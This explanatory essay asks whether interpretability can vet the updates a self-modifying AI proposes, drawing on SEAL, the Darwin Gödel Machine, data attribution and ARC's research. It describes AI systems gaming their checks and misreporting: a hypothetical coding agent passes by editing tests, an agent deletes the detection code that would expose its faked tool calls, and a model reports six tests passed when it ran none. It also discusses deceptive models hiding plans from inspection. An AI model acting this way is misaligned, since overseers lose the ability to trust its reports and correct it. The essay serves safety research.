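# Can interpretability show whether a self-modifying AI system's proposed updates are safe?

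## What does it mean for a learned system to propose an update to itself?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are learned systems, and so are the programs that outplay every human at Go. Engineers usually decide when such a system changes, and they collect the data, train a new version, test it and release it. Some systems now do part of this work on themselves, by writing the data for their next round of training or rewriting the software that surrounds them. A person or an automatic check then has to decide whether to accept the change. Interpretability, the study of how learned systems work internally, might help with that decision. How much it can help depends on what the system changes, because some kinds of change give researchers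 far more to examine than others.

### Weights, activations and training

Modern learned systems are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that specify the arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them, and they normally change only when someone trains the model further. Most interpretability tools read the activations, which are the intermediate results the network computes between an input and its output, and which therefore differ from one input to the next.

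Training changes a network's weights in small steps. A program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges all the weights in the directions that lower it. In symbols, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. This gradient step doesn't specify what the network should compute internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats it as the starting point of the whole field that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

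Reinforcement learning replaces the desired output with a score. The system acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a simple version, the model attempts a task many times and is then trained to imitate only its successful attempts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) shows why this works when the reward is either 1 or 0. The step that raises expected reward is roughly an average over attempts of r × ∇log p, where r is the reward and p is the probability that the model assigned to that attempt. Only attempts with r = 1 contribute to this average, and they count in full regardless of how the system succeeded.

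### Three kinds of self-update

In the most familiar kind of self-update, a system's weights change as it trains on its own experience. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, played chess and Go against itself and trained on the games, so its own play produced the data that shaped how it played next. But people wrote the learning rule, and AlphaZero could not change it.

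A system can also write the change itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" broadly, as an executable procedure that specifies how a system would modify itself to improve its future performance on a task. A self-edit could in principle be any code, but researchers have kept to narrower forms. Two systems from 2025 show how different those forms can be.

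SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, writes its own training data. The model reads a passage, lists its implications, and updates its weights by training on that list, which is called a self-edit. The researchers then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that raise the score, so the model learns to write better training data. A model with seven billion weights started at 32.7% accuracy. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while training on the model's first attempts at implications raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than when the same model trained on data from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, the self-edit also set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and success on abstract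 puzzles rose from 20% to 72.5%. This experiment used only eight test puzzles, which the team had picked because a small model could solve them under the best settings.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code but not its weights. The agent consists of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Python program that gives the model a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, a selection rule picks one agent from an archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. On SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The useful changes were simple ones, such as a more precise file editor and making several attempts per task, with a second model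 call to choose among them. They also worked with a different language model, which suggests that the improvement is in the code. This is an awkward case for interpretability because the weights are identical before and after the update. Any difference inside the network appears only in the activations that the new code produces, although anybody can read the code itself.

Finally, training can produce a network that does its own learning. A language model that gets a few worked examples in its prompt often does better on the next one, although its weights haven't changed. This in-context learning takes place entirely in the activations. Self-referential networks also modify their own parameters, and Zweiger and colleagues cite work on them by Jürgen Schmidhuber and by Kazuki Irie and colleagues. Ordinary training sets the starting weights of such a network, and those weights also determine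 how they will themselves change as inputs arrive, so nobody writes the learning rule by hand. Adding an approval step is difficult because the rule acts on every input and never produces a separate candidate update, unlike SEAL, where each update is a file of training data that somebody can withhold. A reviewer can approve the built-in rule once, before the system runs, but then has to monitor the system as it changes.

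### Current system, candidate, gate

Where a separate candidate does exist, the decision involves the current system, the candidate (the current system with the proposed update applied), and a gate, which is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe one round of improvement in much the same way in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. An updater generates candidate changes from the system's present state and recent experience, an evaluator guides the selection of one of them, and a final step commits it to the next version. In their account, the state includes not only the weights but also memories, saved skills, tools, workflows, and the underlying hardware.

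Schmidhuber proposed a gate in 2003, before the systems that need one existed. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. Zhang and colleagues hold that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and they use benchmark results instead. Their agent cannot change the archive or the selection rule. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two less strict designs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure that makes the modifications can itself be modified. Another recent system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools at runtime, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), and this leaves little room for a gate.

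In existing systems, the tests for accepting an update mostly measure capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an agent to its archive only if the agent compiles and can still edit code. SEAL rewards a self-edit only if it improves accuracy on the task. Neither test was meant to establish safety. For that, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in isolated environments with time limits and had people monitor the changes.

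A capability gate can even increase the rate of harmful actions, as Gong and colleagues show with an example. Suppose an updater proposes two candidates equally often, one that takes harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. If the riskier candidate scores better on the benchmark and the gate always selects it, the rate rises to 30%, and selection alone accounts for the ten-point increase. Measuring that effect in a real system requires keeping the rejected candidates and testing them too.

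For example, a coding agent might fix bugs in a company's software. Each episode starts with a bug report and ends when the project's automatic tests run, and it counts as a success if they pass. After a few weeks, the agent has 1,000 successful episodes and proposes to train itself on them. It fixed the bug in 950 of these episodes, but in the other 50 it passed the tests by editing them.

The engineers who run the gate can test the current model and the candidate side by side on tasks they choose, and record the weights and activations of both. They also have the training recipe and the transcripts of all 1,000 episodes, each with its pass mark, but no list of the 50 that weren't real repairs. The candidate may well beat the current model on the company's usual benchmark, since it has trained on 950 real repairs. A script that flags changes to test files would catch the crudest cheating,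 but it would miss an agent that leaves the tests alone and writes code to recognise the tested inputs.

In the formula for training on successes, the 50 bad episodes supply 50 of the 1,000 terms that update the weights, and each counts as much as an honest repair. We can't calculate from this 5% share alone how the bad episodes will affect the model's later behaviour. Training process transparency is an attempt to find out by understanding, step by step, why training changes a model as it does.

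### Three risks, in actions and in updates

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the field's standard list of ways machine learning can cause accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Three of its five problems matter most for a system that changes itself: unsafe exploration, side effects and reward hacking. The other two concern goals that are impractical to check often and situations unlike those in training. The paper illustrates the problems with the actions of an imaginary office-cleaning robot, but each of the three can also arise from an update.

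Unsafe exploration covers harmful actions that a system takes while trying things out in order to learn. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Designers can guard against known dangers, for example by giving a robot helicopter a fixed routine for climbing away from the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for agents in complex settings, where nobody can list every possible failure beforehand. Testing a proposed update is also a form of exploration. Zhang and colleagues could learn what a new agent was capable of only by running code that no one had run before, so the test itself could have caused harm before any decision about whether to accept the agent. An accepted update can also change how the system explores from then on. If some of a coding agent's successes began with a reckless command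 that happened to do no damage, training on them makes reckless commands more likely.

Side effects come from what an objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective doesn't cover vases and the designer cannot list in advance everything the robot might damage. An update's side effects are changes in the system's behaviour outside the task the update was meant to improve. They arise for the same reason, since the training objective covers bug fixing and nothing else the model does. Zweiger and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they applied a series of self-edits and performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Gong and colleagues point out that forgetting facts is not in itself a loss of safety, but they also cite studies in which harmless-looking training weakened a model's refusals.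 Penalising all change would not solve the problem for robots or for updates. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot with such a penalty would resist changes that other people make to the room, and the same penalty on a model would discourage the change the update was meant to make.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward function in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning. When the system changes the reward function itself, or the process that computes it, this is usually called reward tampering, which Amodei and colleagues treat as an especially stubborn form of reward hacking. The coding agent's 50 bad episodes are reward tampering, because the agent edited the tests that compute its reward. If it trains on those episodes, it may start editing tests routinely instead of occasionally.

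An update can also hack the gate. When its input gets very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to write text that looks like a tool call and its result without calling any tool; in one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. The agent's code logged special markers at each real tool call, and a detector raised an alarm if the model's own text imitated them. One line of agents genuinely improved and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and they report that such hacks were more frequent when the functions were visible.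 They could tell exactly what this update did because it was a few lines of Python, whereas an equivalent change to billions of weights would have left no code to read.

### What changes when an update persists

The 2016 list treats each accident as a single event. Gong and colleagues are interested in accidents that survive into later versions. Suppose two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and draws on it in later jobs, and a successor model then trains on the transcripts. The initial failure was the same in both. Gong and colleagues describe six forms that such persistent risk can take, which may overlap and follow no fixed order:

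- Intent drift: successive updates shift the system's priorities, for instance towards benchmark scores and away from staying within its permissions.
- Error accumulation: later updates build on an earlier mistake, whose apparent success then reinforces it.
- Experience contamination: false, biased or hostile material gets into the memory or data that the system keeps. The 50 bad episodes would count.
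- Safety-property erosion: a constraint that used to hold weakens while task performance improves.
- Evaluator drift and selection distortion: the standard for judging updates changes, or it stays fixed with a blind spot and favours the same unsafe updates every time.
- Risk inheritance: the fault reaches successors or other systems through shared data, copied skills or merged weights.

They sort the places where such changes are stored or take effect into five domains: the system's stored artefacts (memories, skills, tools); its weights; the evaluation and feedback that steer selection; the hardware and basic execution layer; and the update procedure itself, together with other systems that adapt in response. The first two hold what the system has learned. Interpretability in the usual sense applies directly to the weights. For a saved skill or a biased benchmark, the more obvious check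 is to read the skill or audit the benchmark.

The taxonomy describes what could happen, and the evidence for it is uneven. Many of the studies it cites examined only one round of training, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not establish drift across a series of updates.

### The instruments of interpretability

Behavioural testing shows what a model does on the inputs that testers thought to try. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons in the model's internal computation, which might show how it would behave on other inputs. Barez and colleagues trace this effort back to the 1980s, when researchers were asking what the units of small networks represented. They also say it remains unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

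A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for the coding agent, an engineer would collect episodes that people have labelled "edited the tests" or "did not", record the activations h at some layer of the network, and fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. Running the probe on a new episode takes only a dot product and an addition. Probes date from well before today's language models, and researchers used them heavily between 2016 and 2019 to test whether a layer carried information about grammar or sentence length. They have two limits that matter for a gate. Somebody must know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Also, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

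A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active "features" from a very large dictionary and then reconstructs the original vector from them. Engineers use it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so they learn little from reading neurons one at a time. In its basic form, the training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises the difference between the activations h and the reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalises having many features f active at once. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. By mid-2024 researchers had done this on models with billions of weights. The method could help a gate because it might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to search for. But the names are human guesses, the reconstruction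 is imperfect, and Barez and colleagues note that two training runs started from different random numbers can produce different features.

### How far self-updating had gone by late 2026

SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine are research prototypes. The large laboratories report something related but looser, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work on the next AI system while people decide what that work should be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of this intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*,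 people choose what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports how much of its own code Claude writes, but press accounts of the figure differ. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline gives a figure of over 90%. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while humans keep control of the direction. These claims all come from Anthropic itself, and the share of code Claude writes does not show who decided what to research.

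Even so, some of the people producing the numbers are worried about where this is heading. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning alongside his company's announcement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The Next Web also reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, because Claude now writes code faster than people can check it. As the backlog of code awaiting review grows, the case for handing part of the checking to a machine will look stronger.

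## What does understanding the training procedure add to inspecting the finished model?

If the engineers reviewing the coding agent's update inspect only the finished candidate, they might find that it has become more likely to edit tests, either by using a probe or by comparing its internals with the current model's (model diffing). That would give them a reason to reject the update, but they wouldn't know why the model changed or how to repair the update. They can find the cause by studying the 1,000 episodes and the training recipe. If they can trace the change to particular episodes, they can drop those, train again and keep most of the benefit. Understanding training might also reveal changes that nobody could find in the finished weights, although the case for this is still mostly theoretical.

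### Hubinger's tech tree

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), an essay in which AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger ranks interpretability problems by how hard he expects them to be. He contrasts training process transparency with "inspection transparency", which means understanding a trained model by examining it.

His main example is the induction head, a component that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again, the head predicts "B". Researchers can find these heads and work out what they do by inspecting a finished language model. Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed models through training and found that the heads develop in a distinct phase, in essentially every language model of the standard transformer design. Hubinger wants to go further and learn which properties of the data or the loss cause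 such a change. To explain a change, researchers must understand the model at one or more points in training, so training process transparency depends on inspection.

Hubinger also separates best-case from worst-case questions. A best-case question picks out one part of a model and asks what it does. A worst-case question covers the whole model and asks whether any part of it does X. A gate has to deal with worst-case questions, because engineers who have found ten components that honestly diagnose bugs have learned nothing about an eleventh that edits tests. Hubinger thought that most interpretability work up to 2022 had addressed best-case questions. The worst-case ones become harder still if the model is deceptive, by which he means that it understands its own training well enough to play along and look safe. Together these distinctions give eight levels, numbered roughly from easiest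 to hardest:

| | What does this part do? | Does any part do X, if the model isn't hiding it? | Does any part do X, if the model is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the trained model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Understanding how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Using tools that still work after training against them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

His argument for watching individual training steps comes at level 3. Suppose engineers add a term to the loss that rewards a model when their tools rate it as clear. Gradient descent can lower that loss by making the model clearer, or by exploiting a flaw in the tools so that they stop giving correct answers. The loss falls in both cases, but somebody who knows why a step changed a particular parameter can check whether the change made the model clearer or only exploited the flaw.

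Hubinger makes this argument only about training against interpretability tools, but it seems to apply to the coding agent too. A training step can make successful episodes more likely by strengthening either the computation that locates bugs or a habit of opening the test files. Both changes lower the loss, so we need an explanation of the step to tell which one it strengthened.

For deceptive models, Hubinger goes further and merges inspection and understanding training into a single level. Such a model could adopt a very simple strategy, such as behaving well until something extremely strange happens, and its weights might show little sign of the plan. He suspects that the only real chance of catching it is to understand training well enough to see the planning as it forms, but he offered no experiment to support this conjecture. In 2022 he described progress on level 2 as meaningful but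 recent, and progress on level 3 as essentially nonexistent.

### Tracing a change to individual episodes

A rough answer to "why did this step change the model?" needs only calculus. Let P(θ) be a property that the engineers can measure and that varies smoothly with the weights θ, such as the chance that the model edits the tests on some fixed set of tasks. Let L_i be the loss on episode i. One training step on all the episodes moves the weights from θ to θ − ηΣ∇L_i, where η sets the step size. For a small move, the change in P is approximately the slope of P, written ∇P, multiplied by the move:

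ΔP ≈ −η Σ ∇P·∇L_i

Each episode contributes one term to this sum. The dot product ∇P·∇L_i is positive when P and the loss on episode i rise and fall together, so training on that episode lowers both. When the dot product is negative, training on the episode raises P. The coding agent learns by imitating its successes, so L_i is −log p_i, where p_i is the probability the model assigns to episode i. An episode therefore raises the chance of test-editing if the weight changes that make it more likely also make test-editing more likely.

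Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 950 honest episodes lowers the chance of test-editing by 0.01 percentage points and each of the 50 dishonest ones raises it by 0.4. The honest episodes together lower it by 9.5 points and the dishonest ones raise it by 20, so the update raises it by 10.5. If the current model edits the tests in 20% of a set of difficult tasks, the candidate should do so in about 30.5%. Without the dishonest episodes, which are 5% of the data, the update would instead lower the rate to 10.5%.

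In this example a dishonest episode has 40 times the effect of an honest one. This is plausible because the gradient of −log p tends to be large for text to which the model assigned low probability and small for text it was likely to write anyway. Training on an unusual trick can therefore change the agent much more than training on an ordinary repair in its usual style.

Data attribution methods try to trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that produced it. One of them, TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020), is close to the formula above. It saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, calculates the dot products at each copy and adds them up. This requires a gradient for each example at each saved copy, which is manageable for 1,000 episodes but takes a lot of computation for the trillions of words that go into a large language model.

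The engineers can use this without knowing which 50 episodes were bad. They can sort all 1,000 by their contribution to P and read the transcripts at the top. But they have to think of P first. If they measure only edits to test files, they could miss code written to recognise the tested inputs. In Hubinger's terms, attribution explains a change in a property that somebody chose, but doesn't establish that no other property got worse.

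P can also be hard to measure. Whether the agent edits the tests depends on text that it generates at random, so the engineers have to estimate ∇P by running it many times and averaging ∇log p over the runs in which it cheated. That estimate is very noisy if cheating is rare. They could instead use a probe's output as P, which is smooth and takes little compute, but then the probe's mistakes carry over into the ranking. Even a perfect ranking identifies only the episodes responsible, not the computation inside the model that those episodes strengthened.

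### Why the sum fails over a long run

The formula is accurate for one small step, but real training takes many, and the predicted change can't simply be added up across them. If ten passes over the episodes each added 10.5 percentage points, the agent would edit tests in 125% of tasks, which is impossible.

One source of error is that the formula treats P as a straight line near the current weights and ignores its curvature. If training moves the weights ten times as far in the same direction, the predicted change becomes ten times as large, but the leading neglected term becomes a hundred times as large. Engineers can reduce this error by recalculating the gradients as training proceeds, as TracIn does at saved copies of the model. They also need to use the actual training steps, since most modern training software rescales the gradient before applying it.

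Recalculating doesn't remove the interactions between episodes. Suppose all 50 dishonest episodes teach the same trick. After the first 20, the model assigns the trick a high probability, so the other 30 produce small gradients and look almost harmless. If the engineers remove the 20 with the highest scores and train again, the remaining 30 teach the trick instead. The sum describes the path that training took, and deleting an episode changes that path for all the others. To find out whether a deletion worked, the engineers have to retrain on the reduced set and measure P again, which is feasible with 1,000 episodes.

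Some changes also happen too abruptly to predict from the gradient. Just before a phase change like the one that produces induction heads, the gradient might contain little information about what is about to form.

### From patterns in data to structure in models

Attribution needs a property to measure, whereas a theory of how training data shapes a model could in principle predict what kind of algorithm the 1,000 episodes will produce, and therefore how the agent will behave on tasks that nobody has measured. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI alignment requires such a theory, because patterns in the data determine which structures form inside a network, and these structures determine what it does in new situations. Most current methods for making models safe involve adjusting the data and hoping that the right structure follows. But two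 networks can perform equally well on the same training set while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently on other inputs.

They take their most precise example from singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's account of learning in systems such as neural networks. It concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights given the data. For a region of weights around one solution, the negative logarithm of the probability is, up to a shared constant and smaller terms, about

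nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A lower total means a more probable solution. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term grows only with its logarithm, so a simple but less accurate solution can win when data are scarce and lose when there are plenty.

This matters for the coding agent even if the engineers remove all 50 bad episodes. The 950 honest ones could teach the agent either to repair the fault in the bug report or to do whatever makes the visible tests pass, which may be a simpler rule that fits honest repairs nearly as well. Suppose the simpler rule's loss is higher by 0.01 per episode and its λ is lower by 5. Over 950 episodes, the higher loss adds 9.5 and the lower λ subtracts 5 × log 950, or about 34, so Bayesian inference heavily favours the simpler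 rule. Repairing the reported fault becomes the more probable rule only at around 4,200 episodes. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an agent can learn the wrong rule from clean data.

Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and an agent trained on most of the internet doesn't start from scratch. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the formula as a proof of concept, and cite some evidence that real training behaves similarly. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The models first approached a solution that generalised to new problems, then moved to one with higher estimated complexity that had memorised the training problems. The simpler solution was arguably better in that experiment. The theory predicts a bias towards simplicity, but whether the simple solution is safe depends on the task.

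Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning complicates the theory further, because the model's own actions produce its later data. This may be the most important gap for a system that updates itself. If the gate accepts the coding agent's update, the agent edits tests more often, and its next 1,000 successes might include 150 dishonest episodes instead of 50. With the same invented effects per episode, the next update raises the chance of test-editing by 0.515 instead of 0.105. The attribution for the first update doesn't include this effect because it covers only the episodes in that batch.

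### ARC's plan to explain a model while it trains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to use the record of training to answer worst-case questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the pipeline ARC hopes to build. Software would monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it. The software would convert this structure into "advice", a formal description that makes an estimator more accurate. The estimator would then calculate a quantity such as the probability that the model will fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, and further training would reduce that estimate.

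Ordinary testing estimates the same probability by sampling: running the model on many inputs and counting failures. If a coding agent does something disastrous in one episode out of ten million, a test of 100,000 episodes will almost certainly find nothing. ARC's 2025 research update *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see all three together. Somebody who knows the events are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

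ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", a term it says it cannot yet define. Roughly, such an estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a function takes n bits, a simple structural argument puts its average output at 0, and a check of 100 inputs returns 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, keeping the estimate of 0 for the unchecked inputs because there is no structural reason to expect them to behave the same way. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test. If the function does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator can use once it is available.

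ARC's reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that, in ARC's description, no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. This is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this thoroughly, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer of training might still succeed by recording each piece of structure as it appeared. In the "train and explain" version of the plan, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm with a similar computing budget, roughly doubling the total computation. The cryptographic argument is about what an adversary could do, and doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent scrambles anything or that watching training would unscramble it.

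So far, ARC has demonstrated its estimators on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. Their method calculates how each layer transforms a mathematical description of the inputs, without running the network. It tracks the means, the covariances and, where necessary, higher-order statistics called cumulants. For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. They prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

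A gate would need the most help with rare events. Sampling with N runs is nearly useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the same research, reports that the new method sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, using about as much arithmetic as sampling. It also reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. The researchers also trained a small network against one of their estimates, which worked but did not beat ordinary training.

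ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction, with random networks as all or part of the base case. The inductive step would update the advice after every gradient step. ARC's present method relies on the activations being nearly Gaussian, but training can make other patterns matter much more. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on a network with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag".

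Paul Christiano is also open about the plan's uncertainties in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he announces his return as executive director. The plan needs every computational phenomenon to have a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. It also needs these explanations to be not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, which he thinks less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and says in the comments that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which comes from within ARC's own circle, claims that explaining anything interesting requires solving "capacity allocation", roughly the problem of dividing an explanation's limited capacity among everything it has to cover. A later reply says that ARC's updated plan, whose estimators can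 use an adjustable amount of computation, no longer seems to need a solution to this problem.

If the plan worked, the gate would receive a number without a readable explanation. Christiano says that an overseer would ask for the chance that investigating some incident would uncover something horribly wrong, and that the system would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. The coding company could ask for the chance that a careful reviewer would object to a repair by the current model and by the candidate, and reject the update if the candidate's number was higher. This would cover kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of, but not cheating good enough to fool the reviewer. Christiano acknowledges the same gap for takeover attempts.

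A self-update would be one more inductive step, so a company checking it would need to start with an explanation of the current model. ARC suspects that such an explanation can only come from watching the whole of training. If so, a company that buys a finished model and lets it update itself has already missed most of what it needed to record.

### When training has built the learning rule

Everything so far assumes that the engineers know how the system changes, because they chose the rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the base optimiser, such as gradient descent, from a learned optimiser, an optimising process that the base optimiser produces inside the network. The two may pursue different objectives. In-context learning and self-referential networks may both depend on something like a learned optimiser.

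The attribution formula explains how the base optimiser built such a rule. Once the system is running, though, each input changes its internal state without anybody computing a loss, so there is no ∇L_i to put into the formula. Engineers can still run the system with and without a given input and measure how much P changes. To understand why it changed, they have to examine the learned rule.

Researchers have reverse-engineered learned optimisers in a few cases. These are networks trained to take in gradients and output changes to another model's parameters. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2021) examined learned optimisers on three fairly simple tasks and found several techniques that engineers already use. These included momentum, which carries the direction of recent steps forward, and gradient clipping, which limits the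 effect of very large gradients. The paper also identified an unfamiliar way of adapting the step size.

Demircan and colleagues looked for a learning rule inside a language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, compares expected and actual outcomes. The error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new situations, and γ discounts the future. When Llama 3 70B solved simple reinforcement learning problems from examples in its prompt, some sparse autoencoder features closely matched this error, although the model had been trained only to predict text. The researchers intervened on these features and confirmed that the model was using them.

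A reading like this could be very useful to a gate. If such a signal in a coding agent rose whenever the agent passed a test by editing the test, engineers would have evidence that the agent was learning to cheat within a single session, before any change to its weights. Neither study tried this. Both looked at simple tasks and mostly found algorithms that people already knew how to recognise. A learned rule that matched no known algorithm would be harder to identify. Further training could also replace a rule that a reviewer had approved, just as the transformers in Carroll and colleagues' experiment switched from generalising to memorising.

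### Unfamiliar situations, legibility and cost

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who favours reading neural networks like programs, has pointed out that a system may reason differently in a different environment, even if inspecting its reasoning throughout training reveals nothing wrong. His example is a system that behaves differently when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factorised when he wrote. Those factors could not have appeared in training, though they might appear later.

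Filan's objection is strongest against watching the system's reasoning, but it also affects attribution, because the engineers need the trigger to calculate how an episode changed the agent's response to it. A method that reads the algorithm in the weights could in principle find the dormant response without the trigger, which is the purpose of ARC's estimator. No such method works on a trained language model at present, so the objection still holds in practice.

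Wei Dai, a computer engineer and writer on AI alignment, doubts that people could understand the algorithm even if they extracted it. He once rewrote some compression software because he couldn't find a bug in somebody else's version, and his own was easier to follow but slower. Training selects for performance, not readability, so Dai expects the algorithm inside a highly capable system to have too many interacting modules for any team to follow. Training for both would be much harder, perhaps impossible. Filan replied that he hoped some simple quantity might make networks understandable if training penalised it. ARC accepts Dai's premise and gives up on human understanding. It expects that its explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network, and wants another algorithm to use them. People wouldn't need to read the explanations, but they would have less to check if that algorithm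 were wrong.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared the costs of training and understanding a network in a discussion with Filan around 2020. He estimated that training an image classifier then cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 a year, understanding the network was 50,000 times as expensive as training it. Including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio tenfold. Filan answered that later efforts would benefit from what the first had learned, and that training costs grow faster than the size of the network. Shah still thought that researchers should look for an easier problem than deciding whether an arbitrary network is dangerous, because that was so difficult. His figures predate the automated tools that now label millions of features, so the ratio must have changed, but nobody has yet understood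 a whole language model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that understanding training is unnecessary because testing and gradual improvement have worked well enough. Engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering, and theory became essential for safety only when they pushed engines to extreme pressures and temperatures and people died in accidents. The comparison supports their case where systems are very powerful, but it also suggests that a company with a modest coding agent can do a lot by retraining on fewer episodes and testing the result. The researchers also concede that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.

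Self-updating can reduce the work needed to understand each new version of a model, but people have to repeat that work for every update. Filan and Shah discussed whether a neural network is like a laptop, which its makers understand because they built up the design over decades, or like a laptop that fell out of the sky. A proposed update to a model that people already understood would be closer to the first case, since they would have to explain only the difference. But if each explanation takes a week, they can't supervise a system that proposes a change every hour.

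## Can interpretability reveal unsafe exploration?

To collect its 1,000 successful episodes, the coding agent had to run commands on the company's computers, including some whose effects it had never observed. Because the agent trains only on its successes, the reviewers' batch may leave out the episodes in which it did the most damage. They could ask three separate questions about how it explored:

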